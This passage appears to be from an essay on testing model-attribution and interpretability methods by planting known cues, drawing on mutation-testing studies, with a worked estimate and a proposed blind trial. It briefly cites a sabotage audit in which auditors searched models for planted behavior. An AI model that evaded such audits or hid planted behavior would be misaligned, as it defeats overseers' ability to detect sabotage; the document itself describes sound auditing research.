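*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) checked this practice against 357 real faults from five programs, using 230,000 mutants. The researchers counted a real fault as coupled to mutants if tests that detect those mutants also detect the fault, which was true of 73% of the real faults. Another 10% would have required new or stronger types of mutant, and the remaining 17% had no matching mutants. Sets of tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after the researchers accounted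 for how much of the program the tests ran.

Planted faults were therefore a useful but incomplete substitute. The study has its own selection effect, because it included only faults that developers had found and fixed. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 candidate fixes and kept only those whose fault they could reproduce with a test and separate from other changes.

Planted faults can be as hard to find as real ones, or harder. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) found that mutants were about as hard to detect as the 38 real faults in a program from the European Space Agency. Experienced engineers had also inserted faults by hand into seven other programs, trying to make them realistic, and these were harder to detect than the real ones. The comparison is limited because the real faults came from only one program, but it shows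 that an experimenter can misjudge the difficulty in either direction.

Researchers could reuse the design of these studies to test attribution methods, although the percentages don't carry over. They would collect natural cues already found by other means, confirm each one by editing images, and plant cues of the same types in other networks. They could then check whether the methods that find more planted cues also find more natural ones. No existing collection of natural cues seems large enough for this yet.

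### Better planted tests

Planted cues can still set a minimum standard, because missing an easy one is strong evidence against a method. This inference assumes that natural cues are no easier to find than the planted one, which is a weaker assumption than we need to conclude that a method that finds a planted cue would also find a natural one.

Varying the difficulty makes a success more informative too. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that 12 of the 20 planted cues were tags and 8 were changes in contrast, and that the method found all 12 tags but only 4 of the contrast changes. If 1 of the 4 natural cues it found was a tag and 3 were differences in contrast, the estimated total is

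1 / 1.0 + 3 / 0.5 = 7

instead of 5. If the method had found none of the planted contrast changes, its failure to report any natural ones would be no evidence that they were absent. The estimate still assumes that planted and natural cues of the same type are equally easy to find, but that is more plausible than the same assumption about all cues together. Testers can make it more plausible still by copying known natural cases, for example by planting a tag in a fifth of the images instead of all of them.

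A blind trial would also test the people who read the explanations. One team plants cues in some networks and leaves others alone. A second team has to report which networks are biased and how, without knowing the types of cue or how many networks have one. This measures the sensitivity and false-alarm rate needed for the calculation at the start of this section. Treutlein and colleagues' sabotage audit used part of this design, but the auditor knew what kind of behavior to look for. Even in a fully blind trial, the second team would know it was in a trial and might search harder than an engineer who has no reason to suspect her network.
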